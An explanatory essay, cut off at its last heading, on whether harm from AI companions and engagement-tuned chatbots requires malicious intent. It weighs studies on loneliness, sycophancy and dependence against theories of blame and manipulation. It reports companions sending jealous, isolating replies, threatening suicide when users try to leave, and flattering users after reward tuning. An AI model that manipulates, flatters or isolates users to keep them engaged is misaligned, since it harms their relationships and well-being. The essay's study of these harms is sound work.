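# Whether harm from AI companions and engagement systems requires malicious intent

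## The question and the terms it turns on

AI companions are chatbots that people use, or companies sell, as friends, partners or confidants. Critics say that they, like the ranked feeds of social media, weaken people's ties to one another. The evidence is recent and mixed. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites some studies that link heavy companion use to loneliness and others in which chatbots relieve it. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained companionship predicted less time with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being.

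People disagree about whether harm from AI companions and engagement systems requires anyone to have intended it. Some look for a company that wanted lonely customers. Others point to software that scores replies by how long people keep typing, and argue that the harm could occur without anyone wanting customers to be lonely. A hypothetical case is useful here because what the people involved think and want can vary while everything else stays the same.

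### One app, four teams

A woman has moved to a new city and talks to a companion app most evenings. When she mentions that a colleague has asked her to dinner on Friday, the app replies that Friday was supposed to be their night, and she stays in. Over the following months, the app replies this way more often, she turns down more invitations, and people eventually stop asking. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) uses a jealous companion like this one to illustrate its concept of harm. It also quotes a user of the companion app Replika whose chatbot had mentioned several times that "he prefers I don't date anyone else but him".

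Four different teams could be running this same app. In each case, the jealous replies first appeared by accident, after the team had tuned the app for longer conversations. The isolating team studied the replies, saw that users who lose their friends talk more and cancel less, and kept this version for that reason. The resigned team has read the same logs and knows what is happening to users like her. It would be glad if this stopped, but it leaves the app alone because conversations are longer. On the incurious team, an employee wondered whether the app might be putting people off their friends, and someone proposed reading a sample of conversations, but the team decided against it. The oblivious team has never considered the possibility and has run no test that could have raised it.

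The *Model Penal Code*, a criminal law template that the American Law Institute drafted for US state legislatures, grades these states of mind from purpose down to negligence. People act purposely when the result is their "conscious object", as it is for the isolating team. They act knowingly when they are aware that the result is practically certain, as the resigned team is. They act recklessly when they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, as the incurious team did by leaving the logs unread, if the employee's worry was serious. They act negligently when they should have been aware of such a risk but were not. Even for negligence, the Code requires a "gross deviation" from reasonable care. Negligence in the civil law of accidents, the sense that fits the oblivious team, requires only a failure to take reasonable care.

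The grades nest, so that proof of purpose also counts as proof of the other three. Where a criminal statute names no state of mind, the Code's default makes recklessness enough and negligence not enough. The incurious team also sits closer to knowledge than it may like. Under the Code, a person who is aware of a high probability that some fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe that it does not. Had the worried employee brought forty complaints instead of a hunch, the unread logs would be a poor defence against the charge that the team knew what its app was sending. (The rule covers existing facts. For future results, such as the woman's isolation, the Code keeps its test of practical certainty.)

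"Malicious" is not on this scale. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that the Code urges legislatures to drop words like "maliciously" because they have no fixed meaning, and the legal senses of malice do vary a good deal. In arguments about companions and feeds, "malicious intent" still has a usable meaning, which is wanting the harm itself, as an end or as a means to something else. By that definition, only the isolating team has malicious intent.

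The words "as a means" matter because hardly anyone thinks a software company isolates people for pleasure. All four teams want money, which a team can pursue hard without intending harm or even thinking about its users' friendships. But the isolating team tries to make money by keeping the woman from seeing her friends, so it intends her isolation in the way a burglar intends to break a window. If the jealous replies stopped working and users began going to dinner anyway, the isolating team would treat this as a fault and look for replies that kept them home. The resigned team would check conversation length and, if it had held up, feel relieved.

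A member of the team whose app isolated the user might answer that friends are overrated, that the app is better company, and that nobody there thought of isolation as harm. Philosophers disagree about whether this excuses the team. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) distinguishes believing that an act is wrong from being aware of the features that make it wrong, and the dispute is over which of these blame requires. If awareness is enough, the team met the requirement by knowing that the user was losing her friends.

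Foreseen harm, which someone responsible expected, also differs from foreseeable harm, which a reasonable person in that position would have expected. The isolating and resigned teams foresaw her isolation, and the incurious team foresaw a chance of it. The oblivious team foresaw nothing, so its case depends on what a reasonable team would have expected at the time. A team that shipped a companion before anyone had written about jealous chatbots has a better excuse than one that ships now, when a published catalogue of harmful traits is easy to find.

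According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers usually require only that the harm was reasonably foreseeable, though some require that the person actually foresaw it. The oblivious team also caused its own ignorance by skipping the tests. The philosopher Holly Smith calls conduct that leaves a person ignorant in this way a "benighting act". The encyclopedia's example is a fitness-centre employee who throws away the instruction booklet unread and later presses a button that starts a treadmill while somebody is on it. Skipping the tests seems very similar. Wieland (2020), in *Ethics of ignorance*, describes two rival accounts of when such ignorance is culpable. Volitionists blame people only if they were aware that they had to inform themselves better, which clears the oblivious team unless somebody there once knew that a test was due. Attributionists blame people whenever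 the ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern. On their account, it would count against the team if it had tested for crashes, failed payments and short conversations, but not for effects on users' lives because nobody cared much about them.

### Companions, engagement systems and proxies

Definitions of an AI companion differ on whether to include the maker's purpose. Bengio and colleagues mean chatbots designed to engage users emotionally, often in intimate social roles. Knox and colleagues count any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers systems "capable of meeting a user's social needs" but excludes customer-service bots, game characters that talk only about the game, and simple voice assistants. Definitions that ignore purpose are better for a question about intent. Some people become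 attached to a general chatbot they opened for work, and a definition based on the maker's purpose would exclude their cases before anyone examined them.

An engagement system is a product whose content or behaviour is selected to increase use, such as a ranked feed or a chatbot that a company tunes for return visits. Tuning, or optimisation, means repeatedly selecting whatever scores higher on a chosen measure. An algorithm can do this, or people can compare two versions and keep the one that scores higher. The measure is usually a proxy, which is an easily counted quantity used in place of something that is hard to count. For example, minutes of use might be a proxy for benefit to the user.

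In a typical feed the selection happens post by post. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms to describe how. Classifiers estimate the probability that a given user will click on a post, like it, comment on it and so on. The core of the ranking formula multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds up the results:

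score = w₁ · p(click) + w₂ · p(like) + w₃ · p(comment) + …

The posts with the highest scores go to the top. Real formulas often have hundreds of further terms, including some for quality, so feeds often rank posts by more than engagement.

Companies use A/B tests to choose between versions of a formula or a chatbot, giving different versions to different users and comparing the results. Tests that decide a launch typically run for one or two weeks, Cunningham and colleagues report, so they can miss slow effects. When YouTube pushed down videos that it classed as "trashy", watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. A friendship also takes longer than two weeks to lapse, and a test that counts clicks would not detect the loss however long it ran.

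The claim that a platform "maximises engagement" can mean several things. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the weights in the formula, the measure that decides a launch, the goal a team has to meet over six to twelve months, and the company's headline target. People help choose the measure at each level, even where software does the rest.

An early example from companion apps is Chai, whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, wanted longer conversations and more returning users. They labelled a past reply as engaging if the user sent at least a set number of messages after it (one, in the simplest version). They then trained a second model, the reward model, to predict that label. The chatbot drafted several replies, and the app showed the one with the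 highest predicted score. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, the method lengthened the average conversation by up to 70% and raised retention, the share of users who come back, by more than 30%.

That label doesn't record what a user did after putting down the phone. A funny reply and a reply that talks her out of dinner both earn a 1 if she writes back. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a system as having an incentive for a behaviour whenever that behaviour would increase its reward in training. The same idea applies to a score used to pick replies. Whether such an incentive exists depends on the scoring rule and not on what anybody wants, and a system may have the incentive without ever finding the behaviour.

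The people who build such systems know that proxies are imperfect. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a later study of chatbots tuned for engagement, concedes that retention "may not perfectly align with the metrics that are of true interest" and adds average time spent as a second measure. But the researchers hope this measure will capture how engaging the conversation is, and neither the proxy nor what it stands for includes the user's life outside the app.

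User ratings can also mislead. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, using training that included a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that became markedly more sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI thinks the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had kept such behaviour in check. The A/B tests looked fine because the users in them liked the model. Some expert testers felt the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and began to withdraw it three days later.

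### Three questions

One question, a causal one, is whether the app made the woman worse off. Under Knox and colleagues' test, a companion causes harm if anyone is worse off overall than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. The test does not depend on anyone's state of mind. The app, its replies and the lost friends are the same in all four versions, so the causal answer must be the same for the isolating team and the oblivious one.

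Blame is a separate question, and the teams are not equally to blame. The third question is who must now act to address the harm, and the answer doesn't simply follow from who is to blame. Suppose a careful team ran every test that a reasonable team would run and still missed the problem. Few people would blame it. Yet once a user writes in about what happened to her, the team has to change the app, because it can and because the app is doing damage. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* draws the same distinction between two senses of "responsibility", being accountable for something and having an obligation to do it.

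"No one intended it" answers the causal question, or part of it. It means that the harm was not planned, but the harm could still have another cause, perhaps a scoring rule that favoured the jealous replies though nobody had asked for them. The statement is true in three of the four versions. It does not settle blame, because people can be at fault through knowledge, recklessness or negligence without wanting the result, and it settles even less about who must act. OpenAI wrote that its model had reinforced users' negative emotions in ways that "were not intended", and in the same account called it "ultimately our responsibility" to interpret user feedback correctly. It also acknowledged that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while and that no launch test tracked it, so its case does not exactly match any of the four teams. Carroll and colleagues, who write about manipulation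 that no designer intended, say they are "emphatically *not*" absolving designers of responsibility for safety.

Four views divide the debate, but they conflict less than it may seem because they do not all address the same question. The motive view holds that a company is to blame for isolating people only if it wanted them isolated, either as an end in itself or for gain. The optimisation view holds that repeatedly selecting for a proxy can produce the harm without anyone aiming at it. The indifference view holds that not caring what a product does to its users is enough for blame, whatever anyone wanted. The structural view holds that the harm grows out of competition and shared rules that no single team set, and that many parties have a duty to change these conditions, including some who have done nothing wrong.

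## What is known about harm to human relationships

The charge that AI companions damage people's relationships combines several claims. One is that evenings with the app replace evenings with friends. Another is that people used to a companion that always agrees become less willing or less able to make up after a quarrel. A third is that users become dependent and find it hard to stop even when they want to. The woman in the hypothetical case could suffer any one of these harms without the others. She might keep seeing her friends but enjoy their company less.

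Knox and colleagues, who described the jealous companion, mostly offer hypotheses about harm to human relationships, not findings. Their framework links harmful traits of companions to possible causes, such as a badly chosen training objective, and to possible effects, such as poorer human relationships. They examine four traits at length: relationships with no natural end, exposure to the company shutting the product down, anxious attachment, and a tendency to make users feel protective of the companion. Each link still needs testing. By their definition of harm, a good test needs a comparison group with no companion or a better-designed one, which many studies lack.

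### Time with other people

*Living with AI Companions* covers the longest period. It surveyed 1,182 US users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. The link between chatbot use and less time with other people was modest. One standard deviation more use went with 0.17 standard deviations less time in person. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that chatbot use displaces time with people. But they asked about time with people only in the second survey, so they could not tell whether it had fallen. The same link would appear if people who already had few friends turned to Character.AI for that reason.

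*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation. Questionnaires measured loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The trial did not assign anyone to go without a chatbot, so it cannot settle whether using one harms human relationships.

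By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so either change could reflect holidays or the season, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge. Random assignment did show some differences between designs. At equal minutes of use, people with either voice were a little less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. People assigned personal topics were a little lonelier, but less dependent, than those who could discuss anything. The voices also led people to talk for longer (6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 4.4 with text), so comparing people at equal minutes does not capture the full effect of adding a voice to the chatbot.

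More worryingly, participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier scores. However, participants chose how long to use it, so something else could have caused both the heavy use and the loneliness. Suppose a participant's partner moves out in the second week, and he feels lonelier and talks to ChatGPT for longer as a result. Adjusting for his loneliness on the first day would not account for this, because his partner had not yet left. To show that heavy use caused the harm, researchers would have to assign some people to it, or get some existing heavy users to cut down.

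"Heavy" use in this trial is also relative to the other participants' use. The average participant spent 5.3 minutes a day with the chatbot, and the heaviest user spent just under 28. A person who talks to a companion for an hour every evening is well outside the trial's range.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 adults to either chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health (a scale that includes belonging and satisfaction with one's social life), or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

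This is a fair test of the simple claim that companions push other people out, and the results do not support it. But the test is weak, because a trial with fewer than 80 people in each group will often miss effects smaller than about half a standard deviation, and ten minutes a day takes little time away from other people.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a larger trial, which followed 1,364 US adults for three weeks. Those who discussed personal problems with a sycophantic chatbot spent about as much time with other people as those who used a neutral one. So the trials have not found that a few weeks of light use displaces time with other people, but whether this happens over years is still unknown.

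### Willingness to repair a quarrel

The experiments on conflict are stronger, but they measure what people intend to do after a quarrel and don't test whether people lose the skill of handling one.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often chatbots side with the user. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, keeping only cases in which the forum had ruled against the writer. The 11 AI models they tested took the writer's side in 51% of these cases on average. The tests ran between March and August 2025, so the figure may not hold for current models.

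In the most realistic experiment on how this kind of support affects people, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o modified to be either approving or disapproving. On a seven-point scale, those who had the approving version rated themselves about one point more in the right than those who had the disapproving one. They were also about half a point, or roughly 10%, less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour.

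In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's dispute and read a single reply. Approving replies reduced their willingness to repair the relationship by 28% and 21%. When participants wrote a message to the other person, half of those who had read an approving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the rest. People also trusted the approving replies more and were more inclined to come back for advice.

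The disapproving version is an odd baseline. According to a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), it had to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", while the other version had to treat them as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". Some of the gap may therefore exist because the disapproving version talked people into apologies they would not otherwise have considered. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies for approval.

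Ibrahim and colleagues did use a neutral comparison in an additional experiment with 1,099 people. They found that one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This does not contradict the earlier result, since someone can see the other side and still refuse to apologise. But it suggests that flattery may do less damage when the alternative is an even-handed adviser.

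In their three-week trial, participants had 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, while a fourth group had none. The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group. That gap is about the same as one person in five answering a point lower. By the end, the sycophantic group was also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to close friends and family.

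Ibrahim and colleagues think that participants were comparing the chatbot with the people in their lives. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot felt almost as well understood by it as by the people they knew, and this narrower gap statistically accounted for part of the fall in satisfaction. A separate experiment with 592 people fits that explanation. After a single sycophantic conversation, participants expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them, and they felt less need to discuss the problem further.

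The satisfaction result needs replication because the researchers registered it as an exploratory measure. They also chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, where flattery was most likely to matter. Still, this is the best experimental evidence that a chatbot's design can affect how people experience one another. The effect appeared even though people spent no less time together.

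### Dependence and leaving

Evidence on dependence comes mostly from interviews, forum posts and chat logs. These sources can describe in detail what happens to some users, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many users are affected.

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions when they were between 18 and 25. Most also shared excerpts from their chats. The companions coaxed them into talking longer, claimed to need their care and pressed for a more intense relationship. One companion threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. This behavior closely resembles the protectiveness and anxious attachment in Knox and colleagues' framework.

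The chat excerpts are strong evidence that such messages occur, and an audit described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) found manipulative replies to goodbyes in five of six major apps. But Chen and Hiniker recruited through Reddit, RedNote and Discord, and approached people who had already posted about their experiences. Users who had stopped without much trouble had less reason to volunteer.

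In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) searched 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities for signs of behavioural addiction. The signs included anxiety after stopping, repeated failure to quit and using the companion to regulate mood. Disruption to offline relationships and personal goals was more common in accounts of companions that acted as coaches or guardians than in accounts of romantic ones, which the debate tends to focus on.

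However, the researchers inferred the signs from what people wrote, without any clinical assessment, so this is not a measure of addiction. For r/CharacterAI, the community with the most members, they also sampled only posts with a popularity score above 25, which may favour dramatic stories.

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, studied 114 transcripts donated by 110 adults who used Replika or Character.AI, excluding those that consisted only of role-play. They found at least one behaviour related to emotional overreliance, such as trouble disengaging or leaving important judgements to the chatbot, in 63.2% of the transcripts. They found observable harm in 12 transcripts (10.5%), so most of the transcripts with these behaviours showed no visible harm.

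Transcripts do not show that a friendship has faded if nobody mentions it. Many of these transcripts also covered only a short period. Half of the participants whose files had usable dates had a history of only a few hours. Such short records can reveal a worrying exchange, but they cannot show dependence developing over months.

Many people stop using AI companions. *Living with AI Companions* surveyed 439 users a second time and found that 108 had stopped using Character.AI. Intensive use in the first survey predicted staying, but using chatbots mainly for companionship did not. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that four weeks after the Replika trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. That result is evidence against the idea that companions are habit-forming for everyone who tries them. It is weaker evidence about people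 who seek one out, because the trial's participants were assigned theirs.

### Relief from loneliness

Companions also appear to help some users. *Living with AI Companions* cites five studies, published between 2020 and 2026, in which companions reduced loneliness, gave emotional support or helped people feel heard. They include short-term experiments by De Freitas and colleagues. Nguyen and colleagues also point to users who credit a companion with easing suicidal thoughts.

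Relief after a conversation may not last, though. The Replika trial found no significant effect on loneliness, so it supports neither the companies' claims nor the critics'. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike believed it had helped their relationships, but their social health scores showed no matching pattern. Similarly, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot over three weeks, but felt no better understood by other people than the neutral group did.

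Chatbots do not always compete with a user's friends. Fang and colleagues classified the text replies in their trial and found that an average of 23% reminded users of the value of human connection and 15% suggested social activities.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reached a mixed conclusion about whether AI companions harm human relationships, and later studies give little reason to adopt a simpler one. A companion could comfort someone at first and later make other people seem less satisfying.

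### Average, heavy and vulnerable users

The trials have not shown serious harm to relationships for the average adult who uses a chatbot for a few minutes a day. They show that sycophantic advice can change what people intend to do after a quarrel and slightly lower their satisfaction with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small shifts could matter across hundreds of millions of users, but nobody yet knows whether the drop in satisfaction grows, levels off or fades after three weeks.

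In two quite different studies, heavy users were worse off on average, but neither study shows that the chatbot was the cause. In *Living with AI Companions*, heavier use in the first survey had no significant direct link to well-being a year later, once the researchers accounted for earlier well-being and current use. The association still bears on what a company should foresee, because a company that finds its heaviest users are its loneliest has a reason to investigate, even if it cannot yet tell whether the loneliness or the heavy use came first.

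The evidence on vulnerable users is thin, given how much concern there is about them. Fang and colleagues found that people with a stronger tendency towards attachment were lonelier at the end of the month, and that those who had used companion apps before became more dependent. Among people who already socialised little, personal conversations were also associated with less socialising. These results were mostly exploratory and concerned traits that researchers cannot assign at random. Ibrahim and colleagues, by contrast, found that people with weaker social networks were no more affected than others.

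Trials of this size could easily miss a severe harm that affects one user in ten thousand. The most serious allegations concern individuals, such as the 14-year-old whose mother says he withdrew from offline activities and became deeply attached to a Character.AI persona before his suicide. A survey cited in *Living with AI Companions* found that about three quarters of US teenagers have used an AI companion, but the Replika trial and the three-week sycophancy trial enrolled only adults.

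## The view that responsibility depends on motive

Even if better studies showed that the app had caused the woman to lose her friends, it would still be unclear whether to blame the team that ran it. On the motive view, the company is to blame only if it wanted its users isolated. Most people do believe that it matters a great deal why somebody hurt them, but it is hard to defend the further claim that a company without that motive is never to blame.

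### Ill will, disregard and accident

The best-known defence of this view comes from Strawson's (1962) lecture on free will, *Freedom and Resentment*. Strawson imagines that someone treads on his hand. The pain may be just as sharp if the person was trying to help him as if they wished to injure him, but in the second case he would feel "a kind and degree of resentment" that he would not feel in the first. He argues that resentment is a reaction to the attitude people's behaviour shows towards us. We expect a certain amount of goodwill from one another and resent acts that show a lack of it. Strawson calls this feeling moral indignation when we have it on someone else's behalf.

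Excuses fit the account well. "He didn't mean to" and "He hadn't realized" work by showing that the person had a decent attitude all along, although they don't lessen the injury to the hand.

Suppose the woman learns a year later where the jealous replies came from. If the oblivious team ran the app, she will be upset and want it fixed. If she sees a slide from the isolating team showing that users with fewer friends cancel less, she will also resent that people she was paying wanted her to be alone. Strawson adds that the goodwill people demand varies with the relationship. A company that sells her a friend has arguably invited her to expect more goodwill than she would from a company that sells her a phone charger.

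Knowing a company's motive also helps to predict what it will do next. If a regulator bans the jealous replies, only the team that meant to isolate the user has a reason to look for another way to keep her at home.

It would also be unfair to treat foreseeing a harm as being as bad as wanting it. The publisher of a good crime novel knows that a few readers will cancel dinner to finish it, but is clearly less to blame than the team that wants to isolate its users.

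Strawson's account doesn't show that people are to blame only when they want to cause harm, though. In the second version of the trodden hand, the person acts either from a wish to injure or "in contemptuous disregard of my existence", and Strawson treats both as grounds for resentment. This supports the broader claim that blame depends on attitude, which can be indifference as well as a wish to harm. His account therefore doesn't excuse a team that knew what was happening to its users and didn't care.

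### Means and side effects

The doctrine of double effect gives intention a more exact role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, causing a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good is sometimes permissible, even though causing the same harm as a means to the same good would be wrong. The standard example compares a wartime pilot who bombs civilians to break the enemy's morale with one who bombs a military target knowing that civilians nearby will die. Both may kill the same number of people, but only the first pilot's plan depends on the deaths.

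Joseph Mangan's 1949 version of the doctrine of double effect has four conditions. The act must be good, or at least neutral, in itself. The person must intend the good effect and not the bad one. The bad effect must not be the means to the good one. The person must have a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect. Plausible versions also require people to minimise the harm and consider less harmful alternatives.

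An app that sells company to people who are already lonely may be no worse than a dentist, who profits from toothache without causing it. The isolating team, by contrast, uses the woman's isolation as a means, so it fails the third condition, as the first pilot does.

The resigned team looks more like the second pilot, since it wants long conversations and regrets the lost friendships. But it still fails the doctrine's test, because longer conversations are not a serious enough reason to make someone lose her friends, and the team could have removed the jealous replies. Not intending a foreseen harm is only part of a defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that lack of intent would not justify a doctor who treated the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine.

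The resigned team may not pass the third condition either. The team wants the woman to spend Friday evening on the app, and she cannot do that and also be at dinner. It is unclear whether missing the dinner is a side effect of her evening on the app or the same evening under another description. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and nobody has clearly solved it. The problem is especially difficult for companies that earn money from hours of use. The crime publisher, by contrast, has already been paid by Friday and gains nothing if she stays in.

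Warren Quinn's version of the doctrine avoids the puzzle. Quinn asks whether a person deliberately involves others in something to further that person's own purpose, and whether being involved is at least part of what harms them. The harm itself need not be useful to anyone. All four teams draw the woman into long conversations because long conversations make money, and those conversations isolate her. So all four, including the oblivious team, fall into Quinn's more objectionable category. The product therefore needs a larger benefit to justify the harm than it would if the harm had come about less directly, though this doesn't make the teams equally to blame. Quinn accepts that some cases his version covers are arguably not intentional harming, so anyone persuaded by Quinn has partly moved away from the motive view.

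Critics such as T. M. Scanlon think a person's intention shows what was wrong with their reasoning but does not decide whether the act is permissible. This barely weakens the motive view, which is about blame. Someone could believe that all four teams must delete the jealous replies and still think much worse of the people on one team.

Business ethicists have applied the doctrine of double effect to companies. Bomann-Larsen (2004), in *Responsibility in World Business*, proposes it as a guide to handling the harmful side effects of corporate activity, and *Recovering the Logic of Double Effect for Business* (2020) uses it to explain why payday lending is exploitative. Writers disagree about how far it restricts the sale of harmful products. Tully (2005), in *The Doctrine of Double Effect and the Question of Constraints*, discusses Lawrence Masek's complaint that some authors have misapplied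 it and so placed unwarranted limits on sellers.

For companion apps, much of that dispute would be about proportion. A company might defend the jealous replies by pointing to the users its app comforts. But that comfort justifies the replies only if the app needs them to comfort people, and it is hard to see why it would.

### Manipulation as a deliberate act

Critics of companion apps often say that the apps manipulate people, and on one influential definition this is a claim about intention. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as influencing someone's decisions "intentionally and covertly", by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. These weaknesses can be biases that nearly everyone has, or one person's fears and hopes. Influence is covert when people are not aware of it and could not easily become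 aware of it. This separates manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion, which both happen in the open.

The woman can read the jealous reply, but she can't see that the isolating team kept it because it makes people feel guilty enough to stay in. Susser and colleagues count playing on guilt as manipulation if the target is not conscious of the strategy.

Nobody on the oblivious team has such a strategy. The replies emerged from tuning, without anyone choosing guilt as a method. So, leaving aside whether an AI system can itself intend anything, nobody manipulated the woman. She has still lost her friends, much as a mushroom can poison people without anyone intending it. A complaint about the team's app would therefore do better to allege harm than manipulation.

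This definition requires an intention to influence, but not an intention to harm. Susser and colleagues argue that even a kindly manipulator, who subtly gets a man to eat better and exercise, harms him by leaving him unable to understand his own choices. So the resigned team may well be manipulating the woman, even though it would prefer her to have friends, because it knows that the replies work through guilt and keeps them to hold her attention.

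When Susser and colleagues go on to define "online manipulation", they leave out the word "intentionally". This may just be shorthand, because the definition still uses "targeting" and "exploiting", which suggest a purpose, and "intentionally" returns later in their argument. Other philosophers deliberately drop the requirement of intent, including some contributors to *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, edited by Jongepier and Klenk.

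Good motives may not rule out manipulation either. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, describes an imaginary app called Breakthrough, whose maker wants people to free themselves from social convention. One user comes to see several old friendships as merely conventional and drops them. The paper argues that the app seems to have manipulated her, even though she is content with the change. Not everyone will agree, since she wanted this kind of help and endorses the result. But if the intuition is right, a user can lose friends because an app manipulated her, even though its maker meant well.

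### The chairman who wanted only profit

People who are not philosophers use the word "intentionally" more loosely. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In one, the vice-president of a company tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits but will also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. He tells the vice-president to go ahead, and the programme harms the environment. The other story is almost the same, with "help" in place of "harm".

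The chairman's plan, knowledge and lack of interest are the same in both stories. But 82% of the people who read about the harm said he had harmed the environment intentionally, while 77% of those who read about the help said he had not helped it intentionally.

To test whether the effect was specific to companies and pollution, Knobe gave 42 other people a story about a lieutenant who cares only about taking a hill. When the lieutenant's order moved soldiers into the line of fire, 77% said he had put them there intentionally, but when it moved them out, 70% said he had not done so intentionally. Over the two experiments, participants gave the harmful characters an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful ones 1.4 for praise.

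One interpretation is that the ordinary concept of intentional action includes bad side effects that a person foresaw and accepted, even if they didn't want them. Some philosophers already thought that side effects could be intentional. Alfred Mele had argued that they never are, but withdrew the claim after seeing an early version of Knobe's paper. The other interpretation is that people blame the person first, and this distorts how they describe the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this possibility with the example of a runaway trolley. People may say that a driver who swerves into a worker to spare a rare wildflower intended the death, but that a driver who does so to save five others merely foresaw it.

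In the experiments, judgements of blame or praise were correlated with judgements of intention (0.53), but this does not show which produced the other. Strawson's account suggests that at least the blame is reasonable, because people expect others to care about the harm they cause. The chairman's indifference therefore earns him blame for the harm, but no thanks for the benefit because it doesn't show goodwill. If there is a bias, it lies in the further step from blaming him to saying he caused the harm intentionally.

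Both interpretations count against a company that relies on the motive view. If the ordinary concept is wide, then "intentional" harm includes harm that the company knew about and disregarded. If blame distorts the description, people still blamed the chairman heavily without first finding that he wanted the damage. Critics of companies should also be careful with the word, because people who say that an app isolates its users intentionally may mean only that the company knew and carried on. That is a serious charge, but it differs from saying that the company wanted the isolation. The resigned team also differs from the chairman because it would be glad if the harm stopped, and Knobe did not test a reluctant chairman.

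### Declining to look

The motive view has particular trouble with the incurious team, which had a specific worry and decided not to read a sample of conversations. On a strict reading, the team is not responsible because nobody on it wanted anyone isolated. The doctrine of double effect leaves a similar gap. Its duty to minimise harm covers only harm that a person foresees, so a team may take on duties by reading its logs that it would otherwise avoid. This could give a company a reason not to read them.

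Defenders of the motive view can reply that the team had a motive for not looking. Suppose a manager said, "If we find out, we'll have to change it." Then the team wanted to keep its revenue whatever the effect on users, which is a bad motive even if it isn't a wish to isolate people. It also undermines the usual excuse of ignorance. *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, a book on Strawson's lecture, describes a person with a good excuse of this kind as "innocently ignorant", and a manager who blocked the reading isn't innocent in that way.

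But suppose the team turned the proposal down for an ordinary reason: payments were failing that week and everyone was busy. Someone who holds the motive view must then either excuse the team or admit that carelessness can be a fault without a bad motive. The second option seems right to me in ordinary language, but accepting it means giving up the motive view.

Sincerity could also clear someone of manipulation. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner 2024) examines Robert Noggle's theory, on which someone manipulates other people only if they push those people away from what they consider ideal for them. Noggle accepts that someone with a sincere but false idea of what is good for people does not manipulate them. Werner responds with the example of Egon, who sincerely believes that other people are in their ideal state when they serve his interests. On Noggle's theory, Egon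 can lie and play on people's emotions without manipulating anyone. The same would be true of a founder who sincerely thinks friends are overrated. Werner argues that no requirement that influencers put themselves in the other person's place will make the theory plausible as long as it ignores whether their beliefs about that person's good are valid. If Werner is right, critics of the founder would have to argue about whether friends are overrated, not only about whether the founder was sincere.

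### A motive that no employee has

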